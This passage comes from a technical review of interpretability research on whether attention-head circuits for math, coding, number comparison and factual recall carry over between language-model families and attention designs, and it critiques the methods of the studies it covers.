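| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 | 31.7 | 53.6 | 49.0 |

When the researchers removed the math heads, every model lost between half and three-quarters of its mathematics score, while the average on four general tests fell by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by about 6 points. Replacing the math heads' output with its average instead of zero still caused a 36-point drop, so the effect is not mainly an artifact of zeroing.

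The results for code differ much more between families. The Llama models lost about a fifth of their score, and the Qwen models lost more than nine-tenths. Based on the same kind of search with the same number of heads, coding would appear highly localized in Qwen and only weakly localized in Llama. A score of exactly zero, as in Qwen-2.5-14B, could also mean that the model no longer writes its answers in a usable form.

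Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be more localized, but the math results don't show a consistent trend. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost fewer points than either smaller Qwen model. Among the Llama models, the smallest lost the largest share of its score.

### Which heads did the search find?

In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads in the middle layers account for most of the loss in mathematical performance. Nikankin and colleagues had already identified the same two heads with a different method. They found that in a sum, one head tends to attend to the first number and the other to the second. The heads seem to fetch the numbers, in which case other parts of the model must do the calculation. This fits with the results of Bair and colleagues, who also found that the heads are necessary but not sufficient. The model performed poorly when they kept the important heads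 but removed most of the others.

The other three heads are much less certain. Bair and colleagues compared their top five with the top five found by removing heads one at a time. On average, the two lists shared only a third of their heads with 100 tests and just over half with 300. The researchers explain that two heads produce most of the effect, so the remaining places go to heads whose small effects are hard to rank. Saying that two models each have "five math heads" would therefore be more precise than the method allows.

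The heads also aren't always used for mathematics in general. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads found with GSM8K lowered the score on a separate test of plain arithmetic by 60 points. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same procedure lowered the score by only 2 points, and none of the five heads found with the arithmetic test were among those found with GSM8K.

Bair and colleagues define universal heads as heads that one model uses for many tasks, a concept separate from the universality hypothesis. They found such heads in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models, always in the first two layers. Removing one from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in coding and 38 on the general tests. After the removal, the model repeated sentences from its reasoning and answered every MBPP problem with the same prime-checking function.

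Three universal heads have the same layer and head numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. Head numbers are arbitrary in separately trained models, but Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning the 8B one, which probably explains the match. The three Llama models are therefore not independent examples.

Bair and colleagues left universal heads out of their lists of math and coding heads, but their check for specificity could miss some universal heads. In the four general tests, the model chooses between given answers, whereas in GSM8K and MBPP it must write a long one. Removing one universal head from Qwen-2.5-14B lowered scores by about 20 points in mathematics and 45 in coding, but only 2 on the general tests. A small loss on those tests is therefore weak evidence that a head is specific to mathematics. This matters most for Qwen-2.5-7B, which had the largest loss on GSM8K, because four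 of its five listed math heads are in the first two layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two main math heads are in layers 15 and 16.

Some localized mechanisms appeared only in the smaller models. In Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, removing a single head from the first layer reduced MMLU scores to chance but barely changed the average on other kinds of tests. Bair and colleagues found no such head in Llama-3.1-8B. Bick and colleagues found heads with that effect in the 8B model, but only after removing almost half of its layers. The full model may have the same mechanism with enough backups that no single head is essential.

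## Where does a circuit found in one model family fail to appear in another?

Qwen2.5-3B appears to answer questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" mainly with two attention heads in layer 24. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, ACL student workshop, 2026) report similar heads in three other Qwen models but not in Llama-3-8B or Gemma-2-9B, and conclude that the circuit does not carry over between families. All six models compare numbers with at least 98% accuracy, so failure at the task can't explain the difference.

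### The comparison circuit in Qwen

Bhardia and colleagues patched the heads one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the logit difference. In Qwen2.5-3B, heads 24.5 and 24.7 ranked first and second for two-, four- and eight-digit numbers. Each time, the second-ranked head had about three times the effect of the third.

Path patching also identified the steps before and after these heads. Head 20.12 influences both heads, which write a "greater than" signal into the residual stream that neurons in later MLP blocks read. The neuron with the largest direct effect on the answer, in layer 30, gets its strongest input from head 24.5, and the neuron with the second-largest effect, in layer 31, gets its strongest from head 24.7.

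The highest-scoring heads in the other Qwen models are in layer 17 of 28, layer 18 of 28 and layer 22 of 36. In all four models, the highest-scoring head is between 60% and 67% of the way through the layers.

Bhardia and colleagues call Llama and Gemma distributed because the top heads in these models do not stand out sharply from the rest, and because the answer is already visible in the residual stream before those heads.

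### Do the head scores separate Llama from Qwen?

The published head scores don't support the first reason, at least for Llama. The table uses the scores for four-digit numbers. Its last column gives the top two heads' share of the sum of the ten highest scores in each model.

| Model | Top head | Top score | Second score | Top score ÷ second | Share of the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 0.371 | 0.204 | 1.8 | 66% |
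| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 | 0.332 | 0.168 | 2.0 | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 0.317 | 0.277 | 1.1 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 | 0.217 | 0.126 | 1.7 | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.4 | 0.232 | 0.090 | 2.6 | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.8 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 1.2 | 30% |

The top head's lead over the second is larger in Llama than in any Qwen model. The top two heads also have a larger share in Llama than in Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen2.5-7B. If Llama counts as distributed on these scores, so do at least two of the Qwen models. Only Qwen2.5-3B, the model with the most detailed results, clearly fits the description of a two-head circuit.

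Gemma is a better candidate for a diffuse mechanism, since its scores are the flattest and its top score is less than half that of any other model. But the top two heads have nearly the same share in Gemma as in Qwen2.5-7B. Backup heads could also explain the low scores, and patching heads in groups would test for this.

Bhardia and colleagues ran path patching only on the Qwen models, so it can't show whether Llama and Gemma have the same circuit. They say the method needs a well-defined set of heads to start from, which they did not see in Llama or Gemma. But Llama's head 15.4 scores slightly higher than head 18.15 in Qwen2.5-7B, where they did run it.

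The connections also vary greatly in strength within the Qwen family. The strongest one scores 0.404 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.149 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.062 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.019 in Qwen3-4B. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest connections start from head 22.6, which is not among the ten highest-scoring heads. This may be a misprint for 22.5. If it isn't, the test left out the model's most important head. The evidence for a shared Qwen circuit is therefore weaker than the summary "highly consistent" suggests.

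### Where does the answer first become visible?

The second, stronger reason is that the top heads in Llama and Gemma seem to pass on and amplify an existing signal, while head 18.15 in Qwen2.5-7B seems to write the answer. Bhardia and colleagues projected the residual stream entering a layer onto its first two principal components, the two directions along which activity varies most between prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, prompts with a larger first number and prompts with a larger second number overlapped on entering layer 18 and separated afterwards. In Llama, the two groups were already separate by layer 13, two layers before head 15.4. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18, seven layers before head 25.8.

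A plot of the first two principal components can miss a signal completely. Suppose the residual stream has a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 8 along another, while a third direction encodes the answer as +1 for "greater" and −1 for "smaller". The third direction separates the two groups perfectly, but the plot leaves it out because the other two vary more. If a head then amplifies the signal from 1 to 20, the third direction varies the most, and the groups separate in a plot of the residual stream after that head. The head then appears to have created the signal, although it only amplified it.

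This may have happened in Qwen2.5-7B. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the instruction-tuned version of that model completes "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". They found the following steps:

1. Head 14.14 copies the first number to the position of the second.
2. Six MLP neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers, each within a limited range of values.
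3. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these partial comparisons.
4. A single direction in the residual stream then records which number is larger.

Here the answer is present after layer 15, well before layer 18. The prompts were different, and the comparison happens at the position of the second number, whereas Bhardia and colleagues patched heads at the last position. Head 18.15 may copy a finished comparison from the earlier position, which would fit both results. In that case it would be passing on an existing signal, like the top head in Llama.

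Hindupur and colleagues also found that the principal components were not always the directions the model used. In those cases, they trained a search for a direction that changes the model's answer when patched. Bhardia and colleagues could have missed such a direction in the plots for Qwen.

A model may not use an answer that can be read from its activity. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of numbers written in different notations. A simple classifier trained on the model's activity identified the larger number about 95% of the time, but the model gave the right answer only 55% of the time. The separation at layer 13 is therefore good evidence that Llama's activity contains the answer early, but weaker evidence that later layers use it.

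Even if they do use it, the computation might not be distributed. One head in an early layer or, as in Qwen2.5-7B, a dozen neurons could have written the signal. To find out, researchers would have to patch Llama's earlier layers, including the MLP blocks and the positions of the numbers.

Llama's tokenizer also splits 1923 into two tokens, 192 and 3, while the other five models use one token per digit. Llama can answer the example question by comparing 192 with 198, but Qwen has to find the first digit that differs. This could explain why the answer appears earlier in Llama, but it can't explain the result for Gemma.

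Bhardia and colleagues acknowledge that Llama and Gemma may have a comparison circuit that their tools did not reveal. They found that the same search gives a different result in these models, where the highest-scoring head does not seem to be where the answer first appears. This result does not show that the comparison depends on many components.

### Looking up facts in GPT models

Factual recall is a better test because several teams have repeated the same experiment in different model families. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced 1,000 facts through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. For example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

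They added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, in this case "The Space Needle", which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored the original activity in one place at a time, a procedure they call causal tracing. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered an average of 8.7 of the lost percentage points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

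In a second test, called severing, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream but kept that token's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped. Keeping the attention outputs at their corrupted values made no comparable difference. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers look up facts about the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers then copies the result to the last position.

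This finding identifies the position in the text and the kind of component more precisely than the layer. Restoring a single MLP block had a negligible effect, so the 6.6 points come from restoring ten consecutive layers, about a fifth of the model. Using noise probably also makes recall look more concentrated than it is, as Zhang and Nanda's comparison suggests. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between the layers where a fact is traced and the layers where it is best edited.

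Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, although the most important layers varied. Attention in the first few layers mattered more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. The researchers suggested that this is because GPT-J and GPT-NeoX have fewer layers and so have to process the subject's name within a layer or two.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) examined GPT-J using 501 facts. Restoring early attention at the last subject token had a strong effect, but severing attention hardly changed the results. Severing the MLP blocks changed them greatly. The paper's explanation is that early attention helps the model recognize a name made of several tokens, and the MLP blocks then recall the fact.

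### Does Qwen recall facts with attention instead?

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing experiment with 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They used 100 facts that the models recalled correctly and added the same kind of noise. When they restored activity at the last subject token, early MLP blocks had the largest effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on it, early attention also had large effects, concentrated around one layer.

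The severing test points to a different conclusion than this result, which alone would suggest that Qwen recalls facts with a different kind of component. Choe and colleagues severed the layers where each kind of component had its most concentrated effects and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared.

| Model | Loss from severing attention | Loss from severing MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|
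| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, Qwen is very similar to Llama, and GPT-2 XL is the model that depends most on attention.

Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates the role of attention because information can bypass the severed layer. In a third test, they set the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They then measured what share of the model's 50 highest-ranked tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In Qwen, zeroing early attention greatly reduced this share. They conclude that early attention plays a larger role than the MLP blocks in Qwen's factual recall.

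The third test shows that Qwen depends on early attention, but not that attention stores or retrieves the fact. If the model can't combine the tokens of "Space Needle", it will produce fewer related words no matter where it stores facts. Part of the drop may be an artifact of zeroing. Qwen's results in the first two tests closely resemble GPT-J's, yet *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* drew the opposite conclusion about GPT-J.

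Choe and colleagues tested part of this objection with 100 facts about subjects whose names are a single token. Early attention still mattered more in Qwen than in the GPT models, so combining the tokens of a multi-token name can't be the whole explanation. Attention may still help recognize the subject in other ways, since a head can also attend to the subject's own token.

The results also don't divide neatly by family:

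- Early attention contributed substantially in GPT-2 Large, unlike in the other GPT-2 models.
- Zeroing early attention caused a clear drop in Llama-3.2-3B, even though Meta derived it from Llama-3.1-8B, which depended mainly on early MLP blocks.
- The DeepSeek models based on Qwen mostly resembled Qwen, and the one based on Llama resembled Llama. They started from the weights of those models, so they are not independent examples.

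Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP size, number of heads, attention design, tokenizer type and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the split. For instance, Llama and Qwen both use grouped-query attention. Training may account for part of the difference, but their comparison did not vary it separately.

### Facts in a model without attention or MLP blocks

A change of architecture is a harder test of whether a finding carries over. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, on 400 facts. They replaced the subject of each sentence with another instead of adding noise to it. For example, they changed "Michael Jordan professionally played" to "Pelé professionally played", then restored activity from the original sentence to see whether the model would predict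 "basketball" again.

In both models, restoring the residual stream worked at the last subject token in the early and middle layers and at the last prompt token in the late layers. The division was sharper in Mamba, where restoring it helped only at the last subject token up to layer 46 and only at the last prompt token after that.

The components in Pythia and Mamba were less alike. In Pythia, MLP blocks had effects at the end of the subject but not at the end of the prompt. Mamba has no MLP blocks, and Sen Sharma and colleagues found no part of its layers with the same specialization. The part of Mamba's layers that mixes information between tokens mattered mostly at the end of the prompt, like attention in GPT models. The matrix that produces each layer's output was important in both places.

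They also blocked the flow of information from the subject to all later tokens. Blocking it in either the early layers or layers 43 to 48 lowered the probability of the right answer, which suggests that the later group carries the fact forward. They could not cut the connection between two chosen tokens, because Mamba's convolution makes it hard to separate one token's contribution from another's. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) cuts such a connection by writing the main step of a Mamba layer as a table of influences between tokens and setting one entry to zero.

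Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the shared pattern comes from the task. A model that reads from left to right can't recognize "Michael Jordan" until it reaches "Jordan", so it can't look up facts about him before then. This would explain why the important position carries over to Mamba even though the components don't. It also fits Choe and colleagues' finding that Qwen and Llama differ in the relative importance of attention and MLP blocks, but early layers at the last subject token matter in both.

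The suggestion does not apply to every fact. Meng and colleagues found that the decisive token for "Mitsubishi Electric" was in "Mitsubishi", and that the first word of "Windows Media Player" was enough to recall its manufacturer.

### When the layers differ but the job is the same

Two larger models show how hard it can be to compare the number of heads. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) asked questions in five languages that require two facts, such as "What is the capital of Rod Laver's country?" The model has to recall "Australia" and then use it to find "Canberra". They searched for heads that carry the intermediate answer to the final one.

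Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B each have 80 layers and 5,120 heads. The search found 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen that helped in all five languages. Replacing the outputs of these heads with their averages raised the models' error on the right answer 39 to 89 times as much as doing the same to random heads in the same layers. Both models therefore depend on about 1% of their heads for this job, but most of these heads are in layers 14 to 38 in Llama and layers 47 to 57 in Qwen. Since both models have the same number of layers, a difference in total depth can't explain this gap.

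The search also looked for heads specific to each language, and found 87 for Korean in Qwen but only 8 in Llama. Most of this gap appears only after the last filter, before which the counts were 122 and 114. That filter inserts the hidden state from a head's entire layer into another prompt and checks whether the model then names the intermediate answer. It therefore tests the layer more than the head, and the gap may largely reflect which layers make the intermediate answer readable, rather than a mechanism that is diffuse in Qwen and localized in Llama. Qwen also had more heads than Llama under stricter versions of the filter, but those versions have the same weakness.

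Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, found a similar difference in depth between Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For each of 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, such as a "for" loop, Wilam identified the neurons that were active in every example, then measured what share of them were inactive when the keyword appeared only in a comment, a string or a variable name. Constructs with high shares in one model tended to have high shares in the other, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But for both languages, the shares peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek.

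These layer numbers may not be directly comparable. In both models, Wilam counted a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5 or below −0.5. If one model's values are generally larger, more of its neurons will count as active, and the layer where the share of active neurons peaks could shift even if both models process the code at the same depth.

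## Does the attention design decide how concentrated a circuit is?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that attention design predicts circuit concentration better than model size does. The study compares three Pythia models, in which every attention head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, in which several heads share them. Destroying any of the three behaviors tested took 1 to 6 removals in Qwen2.5 and 2 to 135 in Pythia.

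If sharing keys and values causes this difference, current models may be easier to study than researchers expected, because such sharing is "all but ubiquitous" in modern open models, according to the review *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026). But the two families also differ in other ways, and removing one component is not an equivalent change in both.

### Standard and grouped-query attention

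An attention head computes three vectors at each position. The query represents what the position is looking for, the key is what other positions' queries are compared with, and the value holds the information that the head can copy. In standard attention, also called multi-head attention, head $i$ has its own version of all three:

$$\text{output}_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_i$$

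Each row of $Q_i$, $K_i$ and $V_i$ is the vector for one position, and $d$ is the length of a query vector. Softmax turns each row of scores into the head's attention weights.

While a model writes, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Grouped-query attention reduces this memory by letting each group of $r$ heads share one set:

$$\text{output}_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}$$

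The brackets mean rounding down. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads, so $r$ is 6. Query heads 0 to 5 use key-value head 0, and query heads 6 to 11 use key-value head 1. *Sparse Query Attention (SQA)* (2025) describes the number of groups as an adjustable setting. The formula gives standard attention when there are as many groups as query heads, and multi-query attention, where all query heads in a layer share one key-value head, when there is a single group.

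Heads in the same group can still attend to different positions, because each has its own queries, but they all copy from the same values. Venkatesh argues that this sharing makes each key-value head a bottleneck that standard attention lacks.

### The comparison of Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh tested the Mary-and-John task, induction on random token sequences, and recall of facts such as the capital of France. For each task, the study removed heads one after another, in order of importance, until 80% of the performance was gone. It tested recall on the facts each model got right and again on "shared" facts, which all three models in a family got right.

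| Model | Query heads | Query heads per key-value head | Names | Induction | Facts the model knows | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 1 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 1 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

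The last four columns give the number of removals. Qwen2.5-7B needed fewer removals than Pythia-1.4B on every task, despite being five times as large. This is the main evidence that design matters more than size.

Some entries are less informative than they look. Pythia-160M predicted the repeated tokens worse than chance, so it had no working induction behavior to remove. Pythia-6.9B took 4 removals on the facts it could recall and 93 on the shared facts, so the choice of facts can matter more than the choice of model.

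The models also had only weak preferences on the names task. Pythia-1.4B's average logit difference was 0.41, so the right name was about 1.5 times as likely as the wrong one. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, measured a difference of 4.00 in the smaller Pythia 1B with different sentences, which makes the right name about 55 times as likely. With a difference of only 0.41, losing a third of a logit counts as 80% damage, and a small disturbance could cause that.

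### One removal can silence six heads

Suppose six heads in one layer each add 0.2 to a logit difference of 1.5, for a total of 1.2, or 80%. If each head has its own values, a researcher has to remove all six to reach the 80% threshold. If the six share one key-value head, setting that head's values to zero removes all six contributions at once. The researcher therefore counts six components in the first model and one in the second, even though the behavior is spread over six heads in both.

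In Venkatesh's study, removing one head seems to have removed its whole key-value group, which would give all the heads in the group the same score and so rank them together. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the five highest-scoring heads for the names task were heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all use key-value head 1. The top five also belonged to a single group in the other two Qwen2.5 models, but were in five different layers in each Pythia model.

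The next table converts the counts for the four larger models into the number of query heads silenced, assuming that each removal in Qwen2.5 zeroes a whole key-value head.

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Induction | 22 | 12–36 | 28 | 14–42 |
| Facts the model knows | 36 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Shared facts | 50 | 6 | 93 | 7 |

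The induction entries for Qwen2.5 are ranges because several of the six removals may have hit the same key-value head. The removals must have hit at least two different key-value heads, or the first removal would have been enough.

In these units, Qwen2.5 no longer looks more concentrated on the names task, and the induction results are inconclusive. Only the shared facts still show a large gap at both sizes. But silencing a whole group of heads doesn't show how many of them the task needs. It might need only one of the six heads in a group, in which case Qwen2.5 would be as concentrated as Venkatesh concludes. Removing the output of each query head separately would settle this without new training.

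The choice of unit can change which model looks more concentrated. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) identifies the heads that need access to the whole text and limits all others to its first tokens and the most recent ones. To find a sentence hidden in a long document about as accurately as when every head has full access, a Llama-2-7B model with standard attention needed full access for 25% of its key-value heads, and a Llama-3-8B model with grouped-query attention needed it for 50%. By this share, the grouped model is less concentrated. But Llama-2-7B has 1,024 key-value heads and Llama-3-8B has 256, so the number with full access falls from 256 to 128. Those 128 serve 512 query heads, compared with 256 in Llama-2-7B.

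None of these three figures shows which model's retrieval depends on fewer heads. A key-value head needs access to the whole text if any of the four query heads that share it does. If a random 16% of Llama-3-8B's query heads needed that access, about half of its key-value heads would need it too.

Bair and colleagues provide better evidence that sharing keys and values affects where abilities are located. They removed query heads individually, which avoids this problem with units. All six of their models use grouped-query attention, and the heads that mattered for a task were sometimes in the same group. In Llama-3.2-1B, three of the top five heads for arithmetic were heads 13, 14 and 15 of layer 11, which share keys and values. This fits the idea that several heads draw on the same stored information, but without a comparison to standard attention, it does not show that sharing makes circuits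 smaller.

### Is the bottleneck specific to any task?

In both larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive key-value head is in layer 0, the first layer. All later layers build on this layer's output, so damage there could disrupt almost anything the model does.

Venkatesh's own results point in this direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, key-value head 1 of layer 0 is the most important for both the names task and the facts task. Removing it changes the logit difference on names from 1.37 to −1.03 and lowers accuracy on facts to 1.7%. In Qwen2.5-7B, key-value head 0 of layer 0 is the most important for both tasks. Completing a sentence about Mary and John has little in common with recalling the currency of Japan, so a head that is important for both probably does something more general.

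Bair and colleagues found a universal head in the same group. Removing only query head 3 of layer 0 from their instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B lowered its scores by 40.5 points in mathematics and 43.5 in coding. By the grouping formula, this head uses key-value head 0, although the two studies may not have used the same version of the model. The result also counts against the idea that the bottleneck depends purely on the number of query heads involved, because removing a single one did severe damage here.

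In Venkatesh's two controls, removing a random head from a middle layer did not harm the names task, and removing heads from other layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B improved accuracy on facts. Zeroing a key-value head therefore does not always do harm, but the controls don't establish that the layer 0 head matters only for the tested behavior. That would require removing it and testing an unrelated task, such as matching verbs to their subjects.

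Xu ran another useful control, removing other heads from the same layer, in OLMo 1B, which has standard attention. The task was to continue sequences such as the days of the week. Removing the five heads selected for this task, all in layer 0, lowered accuracy by 80.5 percentage points. Removing five other layer 0 heads, chosen at random, lowered it by an average of 57.5 points. A fragile first layer is therefore not unique to grouped-query attention, and most of the drop in accuracy did not depend on which layer 0 heads Xu removed.

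It is also unclear how much of layer 0 Venkatesh removed in the experiment with facts. The text attributes the 1.7% accuracy to removing one key-value head, but the caption of the results table attributes it to removing all attention heads in layer 0. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one key-value head serves 6 of the layer's 12 query heads.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran the missing test on a larger scale, with six tasks and five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, all of which use grouped-query attention. For each task $A$, they removed its circuit and measured the drop in accuracy, $\Delta_A^A$. They then removed the circuit of each other task $B$ and measured the drop on $A$ again. The difference is the specificity gap:

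$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as removing the task's own. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another. For most tasks, the circuits still mattered more than random sets of the same size and composition, so a random control alone would have made them look more meaningful than they were. MLP blocks made up a large part of these circuits, so the result is weaker evidence about attention heads. But in a case study of Llama-3.2-3B, the few heads that the tasks' circuits shared also had general-purpose roles.

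A general-purpose bottleneck would also explain why Venkatesh found the same top heads in Qwen2.5's circuits for easy and hard facts. Venkatesh suggests that this stability would make monitoring more reliable. But a head that is necessary for nearly every task will rank first on any set of facts, and its activity may reveal little about what the model is doing.

Zeroing may also exaggerate the damage. In a pilot with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that replacing heads' outputs with averages often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study chose zeroing as a deliberately aggressive test. Venkatesh's results could show less damage with averages, especially in the first layer, where an abnormal output affects every later layer.

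### Other differences between the families

Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training recipes, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The prompts for facts differed too, since Pythia completed statements while Qwen2.5 answered questions. The "shared" facts were also different for each family, with 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5. The comparison of 50 removals with 1 is therefore between different sets of facts, tested with different prompt formats.

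The model families differ in more than their attention design. In each Pythia layer, the attention heads and the MLP block run in parallel on the same input. In Qwen2.5, the heads run first and the MLP block's input includes their output, so damage to attention in layer 0 immediately affects the first MLP block. OLMo 1B uses the same order as Qwen2.5, which might help explain why its first layer is also fragile.

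Models with the same kind of attention can differ greatly in how concentrated their circuits look. Xu compared Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, which both have standard attention, on giving a plausible end date for an event. The prompts used only words and numbers that are single tokens in both models, so differences in how the models split them can't explain the results. Xu removed the five heads in each model that attended most selectively to the last two digits of the starting year. Accuracy fell by 68.6 percentage points in Pythia and by 0.6 in OLMo. OLMo may still rely on a few heads for the task, because the decisive ones may have a different attention pattern. The removal also reduced OLMo's preference for valid years by about 2 logits, even though accuracy barely changed. Judged by accuracy alone, however, the contrast between Pythia and OLMo is as sharp as the one between Pythia and Qwen2.5,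 even though Pythia and OLMo don't differ in how their heads share keys and values.

Models with grouped-query attention also differ among themselves. In the factual recall tests by Choe and colleagues, the effects of attention were concentrated in one early layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They were spread more evenly across the layers in Llama-3.2-1B, as in GPT-2 XL, which has standard attention.

### Do circuits become more diffuse as models grow?

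Venkatesh also claims that size matters less than researchers usually assume. Within Pythia, the effect of size depends on whether we count heads or calculate their share of the model's total. Induction took 22 head removals in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, which Venkatesh describes as becoming more distributed. But the larger model has 1,024 heads instead of 384, so the share fell from 5.7% to 2.7%. For shared facts, the count rose from 50 to 93 while the share fell from 13% to 9%.

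The same ambiguity applies to the finding by Tigges and colleagues that larger Pythia models have larger circuits. They measured circuit size by counting components. The smallest model they studied has 48 attention heads and the largest has 1,024, so a circuit in the largest could contain many more heads and still make up a much smaller part of the model.

Venkatesh describes a sudden change in Qwen2.5 between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, where recall of facts shifts from several heads to a single bottleneck. The evidence is inconsistent, because one passage says that Qwen2.5-0.5B needed eight removals, while the results table and another passage give one. If one is correct, the circuit's most important head moved from layer 4 to layer 0, but the circuit did not become more concentrated. The study also tested only one model below the supposed threshold and two above it, which is too few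 to distinguish a sudden change from ordinary variation between models.

Bair and colleagues' results don't show a consistent effect of size within grouped-query models either. When they removed the five heads most important for producing rhymes, the smallest Llama model lost the most points and the largest lost the fewest, but for swearing, the middle-sized model lost the fewest. The swearing results varied widely between repeated searches, so they are weak evidence for any trend.

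The best evidence that a very large model can have a compact mechanism comes from an older paper, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). It studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions, focusing on how the model gets from the right answer's text to the letter A, B, C or D. The 7-billion-parameter version could not do this. When it had to give the letter, it scored 26%, close to chance, while the 70B model scored 68%.

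Chinchilla 70B has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each one directly raised the score of the correct answer letter relative to the average of the four answer letters. 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks provided 80% of the total positive contribution. Patching in the activity of all 45 components from a prompt with a different correct answer recovered almost all of the model's performance on that other prompt.

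Those 32 heads are only 0.6% of the total in a large model with standard attention. The calculation finds the parts that write the answer but can miss earlier steps, so these heads are not the whole circuit. For example, one head in layer 24 mattered mainly because later heads depended on it to find the right letter.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B can be roughly compared with Chinchilla 70B because they have the same number of heads but use grouped-query attention. Kim and colleagues found that both depend on about 1% of their heads to carry an intermediate fact to the final answer. The tasks and methods differed too much to rank the models, but this share does not suggest that grouped-query attention makes circuits smaller in models of this size.

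### An experiment that would settle the question

Venkatesh notes that isolating the effect of attention design would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. Researchers could train models with 12 query heads per layer and 12, 6, 3, 2 or 1 key-value heads, keeping the data, tokenizer, number of layers and training recipe the same. Sharing key-value heads removes parameters, so they would also need to check that the models perform about equally well, perhaps after enlarging the MLP blocks to compensate. They would need to train each design with several seeds to measure how much circuits vary by chance.

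Researchers should then run the same prompts through every model and remove heads in two ways. The first is to set the outputs of individual query heads to zero. The second is to do this for matching groups, so that removing one key-value head that serves six query heads is compared with removing six heads from the same layer of the standard model. Researchers should repeat both removals using average outputs instead of zeros, and test unrelated tasks after each removal.

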